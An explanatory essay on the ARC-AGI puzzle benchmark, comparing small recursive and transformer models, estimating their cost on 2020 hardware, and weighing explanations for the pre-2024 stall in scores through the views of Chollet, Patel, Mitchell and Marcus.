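In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a brain-inspired network with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. It drafts an answer, then either stops or revises it. They trained it on rotated, reflected, shifted and recoloured versions of the tasks, including the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs but not their test answers.

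ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports what happened when researchers changed one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on the public score |
| --- | --- |
| Plain transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | up to about 5 points lower |
| One revision of the draft instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight rounds instead of one | about twice as high |
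| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks alone | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 versions of each task instead of 1,000 | within 4% of the maximum |

The brain-inspired part made hardly any difference. The loop of drafts and revisions helped a great deal, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds did over 15 points better than one trained without revisions, even when both had only one round to answer.

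ARC Prize's conclusion that the model gained little from practising on other puzzles is doubtful, because the model can also learn from some of the 400 evaluation tasks how to solve others. ARC Prize itself guesses that training on each task separately would give about the same score as CompressARC. If so, other puzzles contributed roughly half of the 41%.

### The Tiny Recursive Model's loop

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with one network of only two layers and got a higher score. The network drafts an answer, then revises it using its own intermediate results. It learns each puzzle's rule during training, together with a label that identifies the puzzle, and answers without the demonstration pairs as input.

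With the output of pair 3 covered, task 0ca9ddb6 would go like this:

1. In training, the network practises turning the inputs of pairs 1 and 2 into their outputs. It does this in up to 1,000 versions of the puzzle, each with its own label.
2. At test time, it receives the third input, with its red, blue and magenta cells, and the puzzle's label. The draft and the notes start from standard values.
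3. The network reads the input, the draft and the notes, then rewrites the notes. It does this six times. The notes might come to mark the cells diagonal to the red one and those directly beside the blue one.
4. The same network reads the draft and the notes, without the input, and rewrites the draft.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run three times, which makes one round of improvement. There are up to 16 rounds.
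6. The software repeats all this for the other versions of the test grid, undoes the rotations and colour swaps, and picks the most frequent answers.

The drafts around the blue cell might change like this:

```
early draft    later draft
7 7 7          . 7 .
7 1 7          7 1 7
7 7 7          . 7 .
```

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the model reached most of its final accuracy in the first step, and later steps added little. Voting over 1,000 versions of each puzzle raised the share of tasks solved with one attempt by almost 11 points. With a blank or random label, the model solved nothing, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was not in its training.

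The figure of 7 million weights covers the network but not the labels, which consist of 512 numbers each. If each of the 960 tasks had 1,000 versions, the labels would add about 490 million trained numbers.

The small network also requires a lot of computation. It runs 336 times over sixteen rounds, or 336,000 times for 1,000 versions of a test grid. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same weights reduces the number of weights more than the amount of computation.

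### A plain transformer for 67 cents

Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* got nearly the same score in March 2026 without a loop. His transformer reads an input grid and writes the output cell by cell, as a language model writes text. He trained it from scratch on grids alone, using the demonstration pairs of all the tasks together, including the evaluation tasks. The 67 cents covers training and answering all 400 evaluation tasks.

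Two choices made a large difference. The model receives each cell's position as three numbers: its row, its column and whether it belongs to the input or the output. When Vakde numbered the cells in a single sequence instead, the score fell from 44% to 24%. Language models reading rows of digits had a similar handicap. The model also receives labels showing which pairs belong to the same puzzle, and without them the score also fell to 24%.

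Training on each task separately reduced the score to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. This supports the view that practice on other puzzles matters more than ARC Prize concluded.

### AlexNot

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, also looks for a short description but uses no neural network. It searches for simple programs that make few errors on the demonstrations, changing the promising ones over many generations. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. On task 0ca9ddb6, a matcher might detect that yellow cells always appear near red ones and generate a program that draws them there.

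AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public tasks in ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%), at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Icecuber's 2020 program scored 1.6% on the semi-private tasks. The task sets differ, and AlexNot's designers could study the public one. But AlexNot and NVARC's system together scored 31.53%, compared with 24.03% for NVARC's system alone in the 2025 contest, so AlexNot probably helps on hidden tasks too.

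### The bill in 2020

Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor from 2017, cost about $3 an hour to rent from a large cloud company in 2020. By its specifications, it is up to eight times slower than the cards used in these runs. The estimates below count ten V100-hours for every hour on a newer card, which allows some margin for the slower software of the time.

| Run | Hours on newer cards | V100-hours | Cost in 2020 |
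| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC, 400 tasks | 133 | 1,330 | $4,000 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, ARC Prize's run on 100 tasks | 74 | 740 | $2,200 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 288 | 2,880 | $8,600 |
| Vakde's transformer, March 2026 | 1.5 | 15 | $45 |

The second row assumes eight H100 cards, which would be consistent with ARC Prize's bill of about $16 an hour. AlexNot runs without a graphics processor. If a 2020 processor were half as fast, AlexNot would take a minute per task and cost a few cents for the whole set.

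According to mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, an earlier version of Vakde's model scored 27.5% after two hours on one A100, a card that Nvidia released in 2020. At about $4 an hour, a typical cloud price late that year, the run would have cost about $8.

These costs cover one successful run by someone who already knows what to build. A hundred failed attempts would have added $4,500 for Vakde's model and $860,000 for the Tiny Recursive Model. Vakde suspects that expensive experiments may have kept other researchers from testing their designs properly.

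The runs might also have been too long for a contest. At 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC would need 33 hours for the 100 private tasks, and even the 2024 contest allowed only 12 hours.

### Scores near 40%

These systems would probably score lower on hidden tasks than on the public ones. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% when ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private tasks, compared with the roughly 41% its designers claimed on the public ones. If the Tiny Recursive Model and Vakde's transformer lost as many points, they would score about 35% on hidden tasks, well above the 2020 winner and slightly above the record of 33% at the end of 2023. The 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private tasks, so scores in this range did not require faster computers.

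The designers also had years of other people's work to learn from. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to decide which operations their network needed. The larger networks also trained on ConceptARC, which appeared in 2023, and Vakde's way of encoding positions builds on a technique from 2021. By then, other researchers had shown how much training on a new puzzle's demonstrations can improve a system.

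This hindsight makes it less likely that anyone would have built such a system in 2020, but it doesn't mean the hardware was too slow. Much of what the system needed was already available. Transformers dated from 2017, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model reached 31% using only the evaluation tasks, which had been public since 2019. In 2021, *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* applied the same principle of short descriptions as CompressARC but lacked a good way to carry it out, because its hand-built models covered only simple shapes and could not solve most tasks.

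### Scores near 90%

The small systems provide no similar evidence that earlier hardware could have reached the 87.5% that o3 scored in 2024. Vakde found that several runs of his model together solved 55% of the public tasks, and he thinks 65% is within reach. Scoring even 55% would require picking the right answer whenever the runs disagree. More computation does not seem to be enough, since Wang and colleagues report that extra rounds at test time improved their model only minimally on ARC.

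The only systems known to score near 90% rely on language models with far more training. The cost of running such a model would not have been the main obstacle. On its low setting, o3 scored 75.7%. If that had cost ten times as much on 2020 hardware, 100 tasks would have cost about $27,000, which a large company could have paid.

Training the model would have been much harder. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which matched o3's 87.5% in 2026, is small for a language model, with about 27 billion weights. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model, training would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token. A V100 doing 40 trillion operations a second would need about 34 million hours, at a cost of about $100 million. With ten thousand V100s, training could have been finished in five months.

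So a score near 90% may have been possible even on 2020 hardware, but reaching it this way would have required an enormous investment. The estimate also leaves out the later training in reasoning, and some of the model's training data probably came from other models that did not exist in 2020. GPT-3, one of the largest language models of that year, solved none of the public tasks, so companies had little reason to expect from ARC results that spending more would work.

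## Was the stall one of ability, of method, of effort or of measurement?

People who followed the puzzles have offered four explanations for the slow progress before 2024. AI systems may have lacked the general ability the puzzles require. They may have had much of that ability but no method for applying it to a new puzzle. Too few capable people may have worked on the problem. Or the systems may have improved steadily while the scoring hid their gains. These explanations can overlap, and Chollet has blamed a lack of ability, a missing method and misdirected effort.

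### Had progress in general ability stopped?

ARC Prize (2024) opened its launch announcement of 11 June 2024 with "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." It conceded that this might sound extraordinary after four years of commercial success for large language models (LLMs), but argued that the models had only memorised more reasoning patterns and that "More scale will not enable LLMs to learn new skills."

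Patel questioned the two founders about this the same day in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. Chollet said that GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but generalised to the same degree. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. The procedure is the same for any shift, so a model that had learned it should have managed nine.

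Patel cited a counterexample, Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar book for it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data, but he had no way to check. His better reply was that if large models could learn new things so efficiently, they would do well on ARC, whose puzzles need very little knowledge.

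On this view, larger models should have kept failing until someone built a different kind of system. GPT-4o's low score when it answered directly fits that well, but Greenblatt's 43% with the same model does not. Chollet can answer that the search around the model supplied what the model lacked, and that he had long recommended combining the two. But Greenblatt had his first results within days, so the missing part can't have been very hard to add.

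The claim was also about AI as a whole, but outsiders could see only the models that companies had released. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after ARC Prize declared a stall, so it must already have been working on reasoning models at the time. ARC Prize later noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that his company was working on search over chains of thought.

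### The missing method

Chollet made the case for method in the same interview. Jack Cole, of the MindsAI team, had reached about 35% with a model of only 240 million weights by training it further on each puzzle. Chollet said it would have scored 1% or 2% without that step, though Cole and Osman's later measurements for a similar model were somewhat higher. On this view, ordinary language models failed because they had no chance to adapt.

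Patel had mentioned the puzzles to Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris shortly before the interview. The two stayed up that night prompting Anthropic's Claude Opus, and told Patel they had scored 25% on public tasks. In their prompt, they explained the reasoning behind some other ARC puzzles, formatted the grids to suit the model's tokens, and asked the model to write Python. Chollet considered this legitimate. He objected only to training on so many artificial puzzles that some would match the test. A few months later, Berman also wondered whether existing models could solve the puzzles if people "poked and prodded" them enough.

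Chollet and colleagues write that in 2019 Chollet suggested using neural networks to guide a search for programs, and that he described the idea in detail in a talk in November 2020. If the right method was known that early, it is odd that it took until 2024 to work.

One answer is that the method needed strong pretrained models, so the later jump depended on the years of scaling. Patel reported that many of the strongest optimists about scaling already agreed that it wasn't enough. They expected companies to add reinforcement learning that rewarded correct chains of thought, and thought this would be fairly simple once a large model had built up a "library of representations". Chollet disagreed, calling it "the very hard and unobvious part", but accepted that events would settle the question.

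The optimists were right about the timing, since o1-preview appeared within three months and o3 within six. OpenAI has not disclosed how much work the step took, so it is harder to say whether it was simple.

The underlying model affects how well sampling many programs works. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a puzzle once in 100,000 tries. In 2,048 tries, the number in Greenblatt's verified run, it has a 2% chance of writing at least one correct program. If a better model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, its chance is 87%. Both models would almost always fail when answering directly, so the improvement would be nearly invisible until someone sampled and checked many programs. Running Greenblatt's method on GPT-3 would show how much of his result depended on a newer model.

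Pretraining also has a large role in Chollet's account of o3. He described o3 as searching under the guidance of its base language model, and said that LLMs already had more than enough knowledge for this. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who suggested that o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model", with no separate search. If so, o3 differs from GPT-4o in its training and in how much it writes, but is still the same kind of system.

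The continuity argument explains high scores better than middling ones, because small networks without a language model later scored around 40% on the public tasks. The explanation from method is weaker for high scores. The ARChitects' system adapted its weights to every new puzzle and still failed almost all of ARC-AGI-2. On that benchmark, a single update to OpenAI's model later added more points than Poetiq's refinement loop did.

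### Too little effort

Mike Knoop told Patel that he had spent a year asking people in his network about ARC and that "very few people even knew it existed". Patel found the same among experienced machine-learning researchers he knew. Over dinner they told him that a language model would of course solve such a puzzle, but when they gave ChatGPT a screenshot of one, it failed.

If neglect was the problem, the first serious attempts should have brought quick gains with existing tools. The best evidence of such gains is the 25% that Greenblatt and Shlegeris reported after one night. ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) credited new approaches with a 12-point rise in the record since the launch, which also seems to show that attention brought quick gains. But MindsAI held the record, and it was improving a method it already had.

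At least one large laboratory had probably tried the puzzles before 2024. Chollet said that the big laboratories had tried them and had not published because their results were bad. He did not name the laboratories, but Knoop has said much the same. If Chollet and Knoop are right, researchers gave ARC more attention than their publications suggest and still failed to solve it.

Chollet also thought that ARC attracted little interest largely because it was difficult. In his account, researchers take up a benchmark after one group makes a first breakthrough, because others then try to beat that group. ARC had no such breakthrough. If he was right, a shortage of effort prolonged the stall but did not start it.

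The 2020 contest is the strongest evidence against the idea that the stall was simply due to too few people trying. Hundreds of teams entered, and the winner still solved only a fifth of the tasks.

Chollet complained that effort had gone in the wrong direction. He said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years" by ending the open publication of leading research and starting a rush into language models that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". ARC Prize pointed to DeepMind researchers who had moved to work on Gemini, and later wrote that every notable AI system in June 2024 used the same approach.

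Chollet gave no calculation for his figure of five to ten years, and nobody can observe how research would have gone without OpenAI. He had also called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. Six months later, however, OpenAI produced the first system to pass 85% on hidden tasks, and it was built on a language model. Chollet considered that result important, though he could still be right that other routes would have been faster.

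### How exact scoring can hide progress

An answer with one wrong cell scores the same as an empty grid. Patel suggested that ARC scores might therefore follow a pattern he had seen in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI had plotted success on a set of coding problems on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from one success in 1,000 tries to one in 100 takes up as much space as a rise from one in ten to certainty. On an ordinary scale, the early gains are barely visible, so the last one looks sudden.

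The same thing can happen within a single grid. With independent errors, the chance of a perfect grid is the accuracy per cell to the power of *n*, the number of cells. Suppose each generation of models gets two percentage points more of the cells right:

| Generation | Cells right | Whole grid right, 81 cells | Whole grid right, 235 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
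| 2 | 92% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 96% | 3.7% | 0.007% |
| 5 | 98% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Grids in the public evaluation set average 235 cells. At that size, models that improved steadily over six generations would appear to fail completely on a 100-task test for the first five, then make a sudden breakthrough in the sixth.

The last step in the table is unrealistic because it removes every error at once. Steady progress would more plausibly halve the error rate with each generation. If the first generation gets 90% of cells right, the score on 235-cell grids still stays below 1% for three generations, then rises quickly to 5%, 23%, 48% and 69%.

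Real errors are not independent, however, because a solver with the wrong rule gets many cells wrong together, while one with the right rule usually gets nearly all of them right. In LeGris and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20.7% of a sample of evaluation tasks, and its wrong answers that had the right dimensions differed from the solution in about a fifth of the cells. Overall, it got roughly 84% of cells right. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would solve fewer than one in a million 81-cell grids.

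The share of correct cells is also a poor measure of understanding. A program that returned the input of task 0ca9ddb6 unchanged would belong in the first row of the table.

A better model separates finding the rule from drawing the grid:

```
score = chance of finding the rule × (accuracy per cell)ⁿ
```

A model that finds the rule for 40% of puzzles would score about 4% on 235-cell grids if it drew each cell with 99% accuracy, and 32% if it drew each with 99.9% accuracy. Exact scoring, which requires every cell to be correct, can therefore hide much of a model's ability to find rules. But at a fixed drawing accuracy, doubling the chance of finding the rule doubles the score, so exact scoring would not hide steady progress in finding rules. This calculation leaves out rules with several steps, where small gains at each step multiply as they do across cells.

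Exact scoring can explain part of the language models' low scores, but it hardly explains the stall, which also affected program search. A correct program draws every cell correctly, so icecuber's system and its successors had no trouble with slips in individual cells, yet they also improved slowly between 2020 and 2023.

The other complaint about measurement is that language models received the grids as text. Patel said people would struggle too if they saw only strings of digits. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence. He added that a language model trained on some of the tasks could solve small variations of them, so it could evidently read the grids. This evidence is weak, because the training may also have taught the model to read the format. Later experiments with rotated puzzles confirmed that GPT-4 misread some grids.

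Patel expected models trained on images from the start to do much better, but this proposed remedy did not work, at least at first. In tests by Mitchell's group in 2025, o3 still did far worse with images than with text.

### Tests made from what AI can't do

A low score can also come from the choice of puzzles. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles that people can solve, and a designer who wants a harder test keeps only the 100 it failed. The model's score falls from 90% to zero, although the model is no worse. If the next model solves 950 of the original 1,000, including half of those 100, it scores 50% on the new test. That is a gain of five percentage points on the full set and 50 on the new test. Choosing puzzles this way exaggerates both how far AI is behind and how quickly it catches up.

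The first stall can't be explained simply by selection of puzzles that large language models failed, because Chollet made the original puzzles in 2019, before those models were widely used. He did try to make puzzles that resist memorisation, but that was a decision about what to test and didn't involve selecting puzzles the models had failed.

ARC may still stand out partly because of selection among benchmarks. Patel mentioned MMLU and MATH, two sets of exam and competition questions that their student authors had meant to be hard for years, but on which models soon reached high scores. Researchers made many tests around that time, and some were bound to last longer than others. ARC became famous because it lasted, so the slow progress on it is not typical of how AI developed in those years.

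The designers of ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the benchmark, deliberately removed tasks that brute-force programs could solve and kept only those that at least two people had solved. After testing o3, ARC Prize published a post that showed the public tasks the model had failed and asked readers which features would make new tasks easier or harder for it. Chollet wrote in the same post that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

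This is a sensible way to look for the remaining gap between people and machines, and ARC Prize describes the series as measuring that "residual gap". But it means a starting score near zero shows only that the designers found a gap, not how large it is compared with everything AI can already do.

In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, The Algorithmic Bridge asked how many more versions anyone could make, but still held that "there is no AGI until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated". By that standard, each new version would delay AGI until AI saturated it. These delays have been getting shorter, as people outperformed AI for five years on the original version, about ten months on the second and four or five months on the third.

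### What Chollet and others said later

In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% within a year. Knoop expected the puzzles to last for years. Patel asked whether reaching 80% would mean that AI was on track for AGI. Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes," provided the model had not trained on material designed to anticipate the test.

o3-preview scored 87.5% six months later, after training on 300 public tasks. On 20 December 2024 Chollet called it "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that OpenAI's new models had fixed the inability of LLMs to recombine what they know. He took the result as support for his view that scaling alone was not enough, and he did not think o3 was AGI.

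Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *o3* (2024) the next day, a reader called tobycrisford described the score as "a huge update" and complained that Chollet had presented o3 as a fundamentally different system instead of admitting that he was wrong. The complaint is partly fair, because Chollet had been wrong about the timing and had expected language models to need a far more difficult addition than they apparently did. But he had told Patel in June, before the result, that a system that solved ARC would be a huge milestone and not necessarily AGI.

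Chollet did become more modest about the test itself. The launch announcement had called ARC the only AI evaluation that measures general intelligence. In a Bluesky post of 6 January 2025, he described the first version as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He wrote that passing it shows that a system has some of that ability but gives little indication of how much.

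Chollet's claim about a stall also became narrower. In 2024 he and Knoop said that progress towards AGI had stalled. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) wrote that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." That claim concerns only one stage of training and is compatible with rapid progress through reasoning and other methods.

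Chollet told reporters in April 2026 that a rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress, according to Semafor. The rise came within five months, and his organisation, ARC Prize, treated it as real progress in its report on GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication.

Melanie Mitchell was less impressed by o3 than Chollet was. She wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that she had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need little training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule and little computation. The best systems of 2024 met none of these conditions. She called this "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that large amounts of data and computation beat built-in knowledge.

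She also doubted that o3's abstractions would carry over to other settings. She compared o3 to a DeepMind network that learned the video game Breakout but did far worse once researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. She withdrew her earlier description of o3's method as brute force, deciding that "heuristic search" was more accurate because a trained model guides each attempt.

Another group of sceptics could also cite Astra's results in support of their view. While playing, the model kept notes in its own shorthand. In the game s5i5, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For the maze game tu93, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols.

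In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He accepted that Astra was probably a genuine advance, but not that it was AGI, and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. The notes also fit Chollet's long-held description of intelligence as putting together a new program for each new situation, and the view that such abilities emerge from training a language model further. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra to show whether its engineers designed it to write symbolic notes or it learned to because the notes helped.
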